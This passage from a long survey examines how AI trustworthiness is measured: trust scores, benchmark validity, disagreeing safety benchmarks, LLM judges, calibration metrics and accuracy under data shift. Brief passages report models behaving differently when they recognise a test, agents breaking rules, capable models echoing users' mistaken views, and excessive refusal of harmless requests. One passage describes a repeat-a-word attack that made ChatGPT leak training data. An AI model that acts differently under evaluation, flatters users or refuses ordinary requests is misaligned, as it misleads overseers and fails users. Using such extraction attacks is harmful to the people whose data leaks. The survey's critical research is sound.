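The flaw affects how people interpret real results. In *Insights into Fairness through Trust*, Wong, Hryniowski and Wang (2020) applied the score to a small network that predicts whether credit-card customers will default, using records of 30,000 clients in Taiwan. The network had an accuracy of 0.709 and a NetTrustScore of 0.618, combining scores of 0.734 on right answers and 0.335 on wrong ones. They concluded that the model was "quite overconfident".

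But these figures imply an average confidence of 0.709 × 0.734 + 0.291 × 0.665, or 71.4%, almost exactly the accuracy of 70.9%. The low trust score is therefore no evidence of general overconfidence, though the model could still be miscalibrated if it is too confident about some customers and too cautious about others. If the model had assigned 100% confidence to every prediction, its trust score would have risen to 0.709. ResNet-50's average confidence, by contrast, was about five points above its accuracy, yet its trust score was still higher than its accuracy.

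The two tasks are hard to compare in any case. With only two possible answers, a model's confidence in the one it picks is normally at least 50%, so a wrong answer can score no more than 0.5. With 1,000 categories, a network can give a wrong answer with 10% confidence and score 0.9.

The credit-card study also compared the model's trust scores across groups of customers. The scores were similar for men and women, but 3.6% lower for customers over 50 than for those in their twenties. Wong and colleagues consider such gaps possible signs of bias that deserve investigation, and suggest that the method could help regulators certify financial models. A gap could also arise because one group's defaults are harder to predict, which would lower the model's score for that group even if its confidence matched its accuracy perfectly.

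### Scores for single predictions

Two years before NetTrustScore, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, had introduced a "trust score" that answers a different question, namely whether to believe one particular prediction. It ignores the model's stated confidence and looks at the training examples. The method first removes outliers from each category and then computes

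trust score = distance to the nearest other category ÷ distance to the predicted category

For example, a model might classify a handwritten digit as a 7. If the digit is three times as far from the nearest examples of any other digit as from the nearest 7s, the score is 3. A score below 1 means that the input is closer to another category, so the prediction may be wrong. The score can be computed without knowing the right answer, so unlike NetTrustScore, it can be used on new data.

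Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on five standard datasets with three kinds of classifier. It was consistently better than the model's own confidence at identifying right and wrong predictions, though its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On images it added little or nothing, and they call the result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, essentially negative. The score relies on distances between examples, which are less informative when each example has thousands of features. This limits its value for the large networks that most need checking. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) later combined evidence from neighbouring examples with the classifier's own output.

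Other researchers question whether confidence is a suitable basis for any trust score. Lam et al. (2024), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, compared text classifiers' confidence with labels marking each prediction as trustworthy or not. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, the trustworthy share ranged from 76% to 99%, but the researchers still concluded that confidence is unsuitable for assessing trustworthiness. NetTrustScore has the same limitation, because a network that recognises cars by the highway behind them gets the maximum score if it is confident and correct. *There Is Hope After All* (2020) instead derives trust from the network's structure and an opinion about its training data. Wong and colleagues object that this requires knowing beforehand how far to trust the data.

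### A score based on human ratings

NetTrustScore leaves out most of what people usually mean by trustworthiness, such as fairness, privacy and resistance to attack. In *Benchmarking Trust*, Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues (2024) tried to include more of it with their FRIES Trust Score, which covers fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. They describe it as the first metric for the trustworthiness of machine learning, although NetTrustScore is four years older.

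The score adapts a method that engineers use to anticipate faults. For each of the five aspects, a rater chooses one to three risks from a list. The rater gives each risk three marks from 0 to 10, for how unlikely it is (*O*), how little harm it would do (*S*) and how easily someone would detect it (*D*). The score for a risk is

∛(*O* × *S* × *D*)

In a worked example, the risk of adversarial attacks gets marks of 7, 4 and 5, which combine into a score of 5.19. The rater averages the risks within each aspect and then takes a weighted average of the five aspects, with equal weights by default.

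Ten machine learning researchers used the method to rate three models and three datasets. The object detector YOLO averaged 5.81, the image classifier GoogleNet 4.42 and the language model GPT-3 3.19. Rutinowski and colleagues saw clear overlap between the raters, but some disagreements were large. Marks for YOLO's safety covered nearly the whole scale. DukeMTMC, a retracted dataset of pedestrians filmed without their knowledge, averaged 3.12, but some raters gave it 0 and two gave it 5. Participants also found it hard to distinguish neighbouring marks in the middle of the scale.

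Raters choose which risks to consider, so two people can give the same model different scores because they assessed different risks. Even close agreement would show only that the raters had similar opinions. The method may help a team organise its concerns about a model, but the results do not support using it to rank models with similar scores. Rutinowski and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was too small to provide strong evidence.

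### Use of NetTrustScore since 2020

Wong and colleagues wrote that their metrics were "by no means perfect" and that they hoped to move the discussion towards better ones. Others have mostly used the original formula, chiefly in medicine. *Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models* (Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses it because it is simple and needs only the model's confidence. In each round, the paper's system uses Jiang's score to find suspicious images, has a person label 15 of them and retrains the model. After 20 rounds, both accuracy and NetTrustScore were higher than when the 15 images were chosen at random. However, the system also trained on distorted copies of its chosen images, while the random version did not, so the experiment doesn't show how much the choice of images helped.

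*Towards Trustworthy Healthcare AI* (Ma, Xi and colleagues, 2022), which Wong co-wrote, compared networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. ResNet-50 and a newer network, Swin-B, each missed 10 of 200 positive X-rays and raised no false alarms, but ResNet-50's trust score was 0.923 and Swin-B's was 0.963. Ma and colleagues concluded that Swin-B was significantly more trustworthy. However, their score covers only the positive X-rays, so a program that labelled every X-ray positive with complete confidence would score 1. Maps of the image areas that influenced each network are better evidence for Swin-B. Its maps highlighted the lungs, while ResNet-50's sometimes highlighted shoulders and arms.

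A smaller version, Swin-T, missed 19 positive X-rays and still scored 0.954, which seems higher than the formula allows. Even if the model were completely confident in all 181 right answers, the 19 misses would have to score about 0.52 each, above the usual maximum of 0.5 for a choice between two answers. The way the team rescaled the networks' outputs may explain the discrepancy.

Ma and colleagues left β at 1 despite the advice to raise it for clinical use, as did *A Trustworthy Framework for Medical Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (2022). *Deep Learning for Video-Based Assessment of Endotracheal Intubation Skills* (Ainam, Yanik and colleagues, 2024) used the measure more informatively by scoring right and wrong predictions separately. Its model judged from video whether trainees had successfully placed a breathing tube in a manikin. The model scored above 0.8 when right but below 0.2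 when wrong. Its average confidence in its wrong predictions was therefore above 80%, which a single combined score would have hidden.

*Airway Skill Assessment with Spatiotemporal Attention Mechanisms Using Human Gaze* (2025) goes further and treats a score above 0.8 as a requirement for trustworthiness. Adding data on where clinicians looked raised its model's score for successful procedures from 0.741 to 0.906. Wong and colleagues proposed no such threshold, and under their formula a model can reach it more easily by overstating its confidence. A model that always reports full confidence needs 80% accuracy to score 0.8, while one that reports its actual accuracy as its confidence in every answer needs about 89%.

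## The case that test scores cannot establish trustworthiness

Researchers who require a trust score above 0.8, as one group did for its model of airway skills, assume that a test score could show a model to be trustworthy. Sceptics reject this assumption, however the score is calculated. They think the field made a mistake with accuracy when it treated scores on particular test items as measures of a broad ability. Using benchmarks for fairness, safety or trust risks the same mistake, and these qualities are even harder to define.

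### Construct validity

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity because they wanted to test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A questionnaire about parties and crowds produces a score, but someone has to argue that the score reflects how outgoing people are and not how much they want to please the examiner. Even if people get the same score every time, the test could still measure the wrong thing.

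Raji and colleagues argue that developers assembled benchmarks of general ability, such as ImageNet and GLUE, from whatever was easy to obtain, without a theory of what seeing or understanding language involves. ImageNet's creators claimed the most comprehensive coverage of "the image world", and GLUE, a collection of language tasks, has a full name that begins with "General Language". Raji and colleagues compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook that is billed as holding everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms are arbitrary categories, such as a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

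Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful. DARPA's speech contests had a narrow practical goal, so one could ask whether the test recordings resembled the speech a system would have to transcribe. This is much harder to ask about "language understanding", because nobody has settled what it includes, and trustworthiness is at least as open-ended.

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, so the same test can support one conclusion and not another. The usual statistical assumptions are enough to conclude that a model will be right on 90% of further scans from the same source. Concluding that a hospital can safely use it also requires assumptions about the patients, the equipment and what doctors do with the output. Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to state the conclusion they intend to draw, list the assumptions it needs,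 collect evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. By this standard, a score can be part of the evidence that a model is trustworthy, but it is not enough alone.

### What reviews of benchmarks found

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often designers of language-model benchmarks make this kind of argument. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and a language model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 benchmarks and answered 21 questions about each.

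About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of these definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted one. Contested definitions were common in benchmarks of alignment, which test whether models behave as people want, because these benchmarks often target concepts such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of all the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

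Some faults in benchmarks are easy to overlook. If a benchmark's questions come from a maths exam that bans calculators, the examiners will have chosen numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. The score is then weak evidence of how well a model would handle larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues found at least one weakness in nearly every paper, but they used so many criteria that few papers could have avoided one. Pairs of experts reviewed 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference. A benchmark with a weakness can still be useful. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, generally valid as a test of primary-school maths, but they doubt its validity as a test of logical reasoning.

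Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critical studies from 2014 to 2024. All seven researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but the views in the paper are their own. They started with well-known critiques, followed the citations to and from each, and grouped the criticisms into nine problems. Besides weak construct validity, these include poor documentation, commercial pressure, a narrow focus on English text, and dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

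One example is a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. It had learned to detect chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, because most of the positive images showed one. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. Patients with a drain already have a diagnosis, so the model's high score came largely from the patients who needed it least. Existing tests can also miss dangers. When researchers told ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, it eventually output several megabytes of its training data, some of it sensitive.

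Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks cannot be the main source of the assurances policymakers want. This matters because the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help show that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed only papers that criticise benchmarks, so their work shows how benchmarks can fail but not how often. The figures from Bean and colleagues are better evidence of how often they fail.

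### Safety benchmarks that disagree

If two tests measure the same property, they should rank models in a similar order. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) covers 53 language models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. After dropping eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, it compares how the rest rank the models.

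Desai and colleagues measured how closely tests agree on the ranking of models, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tests of knowledge or reasoning mostly agreed with other tests of the same ability, but safety tests often did not. For bias, for refusing harmful requests and for recognising unsafe content, many pairs of tests had correlations close to zero or below. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model leads on one bias test, even if the model trails on another.

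BBQ, a popular test of bias, may mostly measure reasoning. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons poorly about what the text implies. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests, by an average of 0.15. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model, so readers could mistake better reasoning for less bias.

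Another test, DecodingTrust-Fair, asks models to use details such as race, gender, age and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It scores them on how much the predictions differ between groups. A model whose predictions more accurately reflect real income inequality may therefore score worse.

Weak agreement does not prove that the safety tests are bad, because bias in hiring advice and bias in jokes may be different things. It can also make sense to add up measures that don't rise and fall together, as doctors do with the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs such as pulse and muscle tone. But weak agreement is a serious problem for anyone who reports one test as *the* measure of bias. Desai and colleagues also did not control for general ability, which can make tests of different properties agree.

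### Language models as judges

Many safety tests ask for free-form answers, and developers often have a language model grade them because people are slow and expensive. Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal that were scored in different ways. Two tests that both used a language model as judge tended to rank models similarly, and sharing this scoring method predicted agreement better than testing the same property did. Writing an answer may take different abilities from choosing one, so the judges were not necessarily wrong. But a model's rank on a refusal test may depend as much on how the test is scored as on refusal.

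Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the figures for rare failures. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 95% of transcripts in which an agent broke a rule and 95% of those in which it didn't. An agent that breaks rules in 2% of its tasks will appear to break them in 6.8% (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05), and most of these apparent violations will be false alarms. An agent that breaks rules half as often will appear to do so in 5.9% of tasks. The judge's results rank the two agents correctly, but they greatly overstate both rates and hide most of the twofold difference between them.

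The agent reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge and found violations in 5% of GPT-5.2's airline tasks. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one clean transcript in 20, false alarms alone could account for the 5%. GPT-4o's actual error rate may be much lower, but a reader needs to know it before relying on the result.

### How calibration can mislead

Calibration avoids both of these problems because it can be calculated with an exact formula, and without a judge when the right answers are known. But a model can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative, like the earlier classifier that gave every prediction 90% confidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and a doctor has time to examine only 100 of them. A program that gives every patient a 10% chance of being ill is perfectly calibrated, but the doctor still has to choose at random and will find about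 ten of the ill patients.

A second program gives 100 patients a 40% chance of being ill, and 80 of them are. It gives the other 900 a 1% chance, and 20 of them are ill. These probabilities are about half as high as they should be, so the program has a calibration error of about 0.05, while the first has none. Yet a doctor could use it to find 80 of the ill patients by examining the 100 it rates at 40%. The second program does have the better Brier score, at 0.052 against 0.090.

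Expected calibration error also depends on how the tester groups the answers by confidence. Suppose a model gives 500 answers at 72% confidence, of which 62% are right, and 500 at 78% confidence, of which 88% are right. If the groups are ten percentage points wide, all 1,000 answers fall into the 70% to 80% group. Average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the error is zero. If the groups are five points wide, the two sets fall into separate groups and the error is 0.10.

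Small groups cause a different problem. If a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer at about 80% confidence and testers split its answers into groups of ten, some groups will by luck contain six right answers and others ten. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is about ten percentage points, so this model also gets an expected calibration error of about 0.10. Published calibration errors are therefore hard to compare unless the testers used similar groups and similar numbers of answers.

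In *U-Trustworthy Models*, Vashistha and Farahi (2024) argue more generally that trustworthiness does not require calibration. They consider yes-or-no decisions in which the user acts whenever a model's score passes a cutoff. They call a model U-trustworthy (the U stands for utility) if no other model could give the user better results on average, for any of a broad range of gains and losses. They prove that a model meets this standard if it ranks all cases in the same order as their true probabilities. Its probabilities can still be wrong. For example, halving or squaring every score would not affect the best decisions available, because the user could move the cutoff to compensate.

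They recommend judging models by AUC, the same measure as the discrimination score for agents but applied to positive and negative cases, with ties counting as half. The two medical programs would score 0.5 and 0.89. In 400 simulated datasets, a calibrated model that Vashistha and Farahi had designed to be poor consistently led to worse decisions than a miscalibrated model with the right ranking. They also compared three standard methods for predicting which American households own their home:

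| Measure (higher is better, except Brier score) | Random forest | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.797 | 0.788 | 0.785 |
| Accuracy | 0.731 | 0.736 | 0.731 |
| Brier score | 0.182 | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| NetTrustScore | 0.580 | 0.591 | 0.598 |
| Accuracy at the best cutoff | 0.744 | 0.739 | 0.735 |

AUC ranks the methods in the same order as their accuracy at the best cutoff, and NetTrustScore ranks them in the reverse order. But the best and worst methods differ by less than one percentage point at that cutoff, and each figure has a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The theorem and the simulation are therefore stronger evidence than this table.

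The theorem applies only to models with a perfect ranking. When two models both rank imperfectly, the one with the higher AUC can still be worse at the cutoff a particular user needs. Vashistha and Farahi acknowledge that the highest achievable AUC on a given task is unknown, which makes it hard to test whether a model is U-trustworthy. A U-trustworthy model can still be wrong 40% of the time if the task allows nothing better. Calibration also matters when people read the probability itself. A patient told the risk is 40% when it is really 80% may decline treatment. Vashistha and Farahi exclude such uses from their framework, so their result shows that calibration is poor evidence of trustworthiness but does not establish that a high AUC makes a model trustworthy.

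### Trust and reliance

Vashistha and Farahi define trustworthiness as competence at a task and deliberately leave out motives, which some philosophers consider essential. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Trusting people means depending on their good will, which leaves one open to betrayal. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use them as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits rather than his good will.

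Mark Ryan applied this distinction to machines in *In AI We Trust* (2020), which examines three accounts of trust. Under the rational account, trusting someone means predicting from past performance that they will do what one expects. AI can meet this condition, but Ryan argues that this is only reliance. The affective account requires good will, which AI lacks because it has no emotions. The normative account requires a party that people can hold responsible, which rules out a program. Ryan concludes that machines can be reliable but not trustworthy. If so, no test score can show that a model is trustworthy. Ryan also criticises the European Commission's expert group for promoting "trustworthy AI", because the phrase draws attention away from the responsibility of those who build and use AI.

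In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) define trustworthiness in a way that machines can meet. In their account, a user trusts a model to keep a specific commitment, called a contract, such as staying accurate on a certain type of scan or not revealing private data. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it, and the user's trust is warranted if that ability causes the trust. One can check this, at least in principle, by changing the ability and seeing whether the trust changes too. If doctors would trust a diagnostic model just as much after someone had secretly damaged it, their trust is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues accept test results as one possible source of warranted trust, alongside expert opinion and experience after release.

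Much of this dispute is about the word "trustworthiness". Ryan agrees that machines can be reliable, and Jacovi and colleagues say that their concept differs from trustworthiness between people. But both positions count against a general trust score. For Jacovi and colleagues, a model is trustworthy only with respect to a particular commitment, so a score that is not tied to one is incomplete. Ryan's concern about responsibility applies even to an excellent score, which does not determine who is responsible for the harm when a model fails.

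### Audits, incident records and safety cases

Sceptics want evidence about a particular system in a particular use instead of general scores. Auditors can examine how a company built a system and how its staff use it, and look for failures that no benchmark designer anticipated. Incident records show what went wrong in practice. A safety case, which the nuclear and offshore oil industries use, is a structured argument that starts with a claim such as "this agent will not issue refunds without authorisation". The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, so that a critic can challenge the weakest. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a similar four-step process for interpreting a benchmark score.

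Evidence from ordinary use is also valuable because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audits, a judge found signs in the model's internal activity that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

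The alternatives to test scores also have weaknesses. Auditors depend on companies for access. Incident records accumulate only after something has gone wrong, and they are hard to interpret without a count of uses, since ten reported errors could come from a thousand requests or ten million. Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests. Eriksson and colleagues want standard methods for judging which benchmarks deserve trust, and they don't propose abandoning benchmarks.

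### What a flawed test can still reveal

Defenders of measurement reply that a test can be useful without certifying anything. A single transcript can disprove a developer's claim that an agent never opens an account without checking the customer's identity, even though a hundred transcripts without a violation cannot prove it. The profile by Rabanser and colleagues identified an agent that lost 38% of its accuracy when its tools failed, though it did not establish that any agent was reliable. A buyer would want to know about that loss even if the rest of the profile were doubtful.

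Measurement also uncovered several of the faults that sceptics cite. Researchers confirmed the chest-drain problem by removing the images with drains, and Desai and colleagues raised doubts about BBQ by comparing scores. Comparing scores can also support a benchmark. OR-Bench tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and its rankings agreed much more closely with those of similar tests than with those of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension tests. Models that did well on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests with harmless ones, so someone who looked only at the harmful-request tests could mistake excessive caution for safety.

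This reply works only when a bad score reflects a real failure. A wrong answer on BBQ is a mistake whether it comes from a stereotype or from poor reasoning, although a developer who misreads the cause may fix the wrong thing. With DecodingTrust-Fair, a bad score might come from accurate knowledge of who earns what. Training a model to improve that score could make the model less informed about inequality without making its decisions any fairer.

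## Whether trustworthiness rises with accuracy or costs it

Training a model to improve one property can worsen another. Measuring robustness, calibration and the other parts of trustworthiness separately adds little if they improve whenever accuracy does. But if improving them lowers accuracy, a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy rewards developers for giving them up. Researchers have studied how these properties relate by comparing large numbers of models, and by changing one property of a model and measuring the effect on the others.

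### Accuracy before and after a change of data

Recht and colleagues found that image classifiers kept their ranking on new test images, but they had collected those images in the same way as the originals. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied larger changes in the data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and tested each on data like its training data and on data that differed in a known way, such as satellite images from later years or wildlife photographs from cameras in new places.

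They converted both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal curve, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, most models lay close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the change) ≈ *a* × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + *b*

R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
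| CIFAR-10 | New test set made in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same ten classes, pictures taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | The new test set of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
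| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10 and several of the other datasets, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along a single line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy after the data changed. In these cases, raising ordinary accuracy also raises accuracy on the changed data, and ranking models by either measure gives nearly the same order.

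Miller and colleagues proved that such a line can arise in a simple case. Suppose the inputs from two classes form two round clouds in a space with many dimensions. In the new data, the clouds are closer together and shifted in a random direction. Φ⁻¹(accuracy) then shrinks by nearly the same factor for every classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary. If the factor is 0.7, a model with 84.1% accuracy (Φ⁻¹ = 1) falls to 75.8%, and one with 97.7% (Φ⁻¹ = 2) falls to 91.9%. The proof assumes that the shift is unrelated to the models. If an attacker chooses the shift after studying the models, two models with the same ordinary accuracy can have very different accuracy on the shifted data.

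The linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on changed data also fails for some accidental changes. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, which may stain and scan their samples differently, and the task is to identify the images that contain a tumour. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals' images, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The relationship was also weak when random noise was added to CIFAR-10 pictures, with an R² of only 0.44, but the R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures.

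Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several datasets on which models that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate on changed data. They add that researchers often choose which models to study by their accuracy on familiar data. This discards the models that would reveal the inverse pattern, so earlier studies may have made the positive correlation between the two accuracies look more universal than it is.

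*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) offers one explanation. If some training examples have wrong labels, a model can fit them only by using details that have nothing to do with the task. Using these details does little harm while the data stay the same, but causes errors once the data change. Sanyal and colleagues proved that, for a simple linear classifier, mislabeled data and enough irrelevant features can lead to a large error after the change.

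So the line is good evidence for many collections of everyday images, but a hospital could not rely on it. In the tissue example, the models' accuracy on the old data was almost no help in predicting which of them would work at the new hospital.

### Which safety benchmarks track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how far safety benchmarks for language models measure something other than general ability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 knowledge and reasoning benchmarks into one capability score, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score accounted for about 71% of that variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

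| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Rejecting common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotypes | 28.5% |
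| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attack text | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. By that standard, QuALITY, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are almost capability tests themselves. Ren and colleagues found this pattern in about half of the safety benchmarks. Such benchmarks make it easy to present gains in capability as gains in safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

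Scores on tests of knowledge tended to rise with capability, while scores on tests of behaviour often did not. More capable models are better at identifying which act is wrong, but those in this sample were also more likely to repeat a user's mistaken opinion. The WMDP result follows almost directly from the scoring, because the test deducts points for knowledge. Both patterns can appear in one dataset. On BBQ, a bias test with questions such as who is strong, the correlation with capability was 76.8% when the text supplied the answer and −37.3% when it did not.

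A safety benchmark can help someone choose between two models even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If capability and safety scores both follow a normal distribution with a rank correlation of 80%, choosing the more capable of two random models would pick the one with the worse safety score about 20% of the time. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, because a test that returned random numbers would also have a low correlation with capability.

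The models in this study are also now old, with Llama-3 70B among the most capable, and the correlations may have changed since. Ren and colleagues suspect that the correlation has already changed for ANLI, a set of language questions people wrote to trick earlier models. ANLI may once have measured a property separate from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%.

### Calibration and the Brier score

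Whether calibration improves with accuracy depends almost entirely on the formula used to measure calibration. Ren and colleagues measured calibration error as the typical size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy was 20.1% for language models and 15.2% for image classifiers. For the Brier score, the correlations were 95.5% and 98.5%.

The reason lies in the two parts of the Brier score shown earlier. The squared gap between stated confidence and the true chance of being right, *q*, measures calibration. The other part, *q*(1 − *q*), shrinks as answers become more reliably right, and it usually varies more between models. A classifier that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. The overconfident classifier from the earlier comparison, right 90% of the time at 99% confidence, is much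 worse calibrated but gets a better score of 0.098.

Ren and colleagues therefore recommend calibration error over the Brier score. That is sensible for anyone who wants to know whether models' confidence is becoming better calibrated, separately from whether their accuracy is improving. For a single overall score, the Brier score has the advantage of combining calibration with accuracy, since a perfectly calibrated model can still be uninformative. But ranking models on a leaderboard by Brier score instead of accuracy would probably change their order very little.

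### Nine properties of 326 image classifiers

The broadest comparison, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2026), measured nine properties of 326 published ImageNet classifiers. Besides accuracy, it measured three kinds of robustness, each as the share of its ordinary accuracy that a model kept under deliberate attack, on corrupted images such as blurred ones, or on images in another style, such as sketches. The other five properties were calibration error, class balance (how evenly the model did across the 1,000 categories), object focus (whether it relied on the object instead of the background), shape bias (whether it relied on shape instead of texture) and the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network.

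More accurate models tended to be more robust to attacks and to new image styles. They also tended to focus more on the object and its shape, to have better class balance and lower calibration error, and to be larger. Hesse and colleagues conclude that there are only a few trade-offs between the properties, and that most properties, other than calibration and size, improve together.

This supports the case for ranking by accuracy, at least as a first filter. But class balance here is measured across categories such as teapots and terriers, so it provides little evidence about fairness to people. The correlations also depend on the choice of models. Convolutional networks that withstood attacks better tended to do worse on corrupted images and new styles, while the opposite was true of Transformers. The negative relationship appeared only in convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet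 data, not in those trained on a larger version.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Even when there is a general trend, models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in trustworthiness. In the study by Hesse and colleagues, ResNet-50 and CLIP-L/14 both have an accuracy of 76%. ResNet-50 was trained on labeled ImageNet photographs, while CLIP-L/14 was trained on 400 million images with captions.

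| Property | ResNet-50 | CLIP-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Share of accuracy kept under attack | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Share kept on corrupted images | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Share kept on images in other styles | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0021 | 0.0110 |
| Class balance | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Shape bias | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Parameters (millions) | 25 | 427 |

CLIP was slightly more accurate on sketches, silhouettes and similar images than on ordinary photographs, whereas ResNet-50 lost half its accuracy. But ResNet-50's confidence was more trustworthy, and it is one-seventeenth the size of CLIP. Their accuracy scores on ordinary photographs alone give no reason to prefer either model. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* likewise compares models with similar ImageNet accuracy and computing needs, and finds that they behave differently in other ways.

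The models in each pair differ in design and training data, so their different behavior is unsurprising, but nearly identical models can also behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs but varied much more on corrupted ones. Many different models can fit the same training data with similar accuracy, and chance determines which one a developer gets.

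Ganesh (2023), in *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, measured how large such differences can be. Ganesh trained 65 networks to classify the perceived gender of people in photographs, varying the random numbers, the network design and training settings such as the learning rate. To compare different properties, Ganesh expressed each as accuracy on an altered test:

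| Test | Gap between best and worst network (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All test photographs | 1.12 |
| People labeled Asian, the smallest racial group tested | 3.24 |
| Photographs from a different collection | 3.51 |
| Random noise added to the output, to protect privacy | 5.30 |
| Small deliberate changes to the image | 5.53 |

The gap between networks was widest for small groups. Overall accuracy ranged only from 92.05% to 93.17%, but for older Asian people it ranged from 88.46% to 98.08%. Those last two percentages match 46 and 51 correct answers out of 52, so the gap may come down to five photographs, which is too few to say that any one network is biased. It does show that someone in this group could get different results from two networks with similar overall accuracy.

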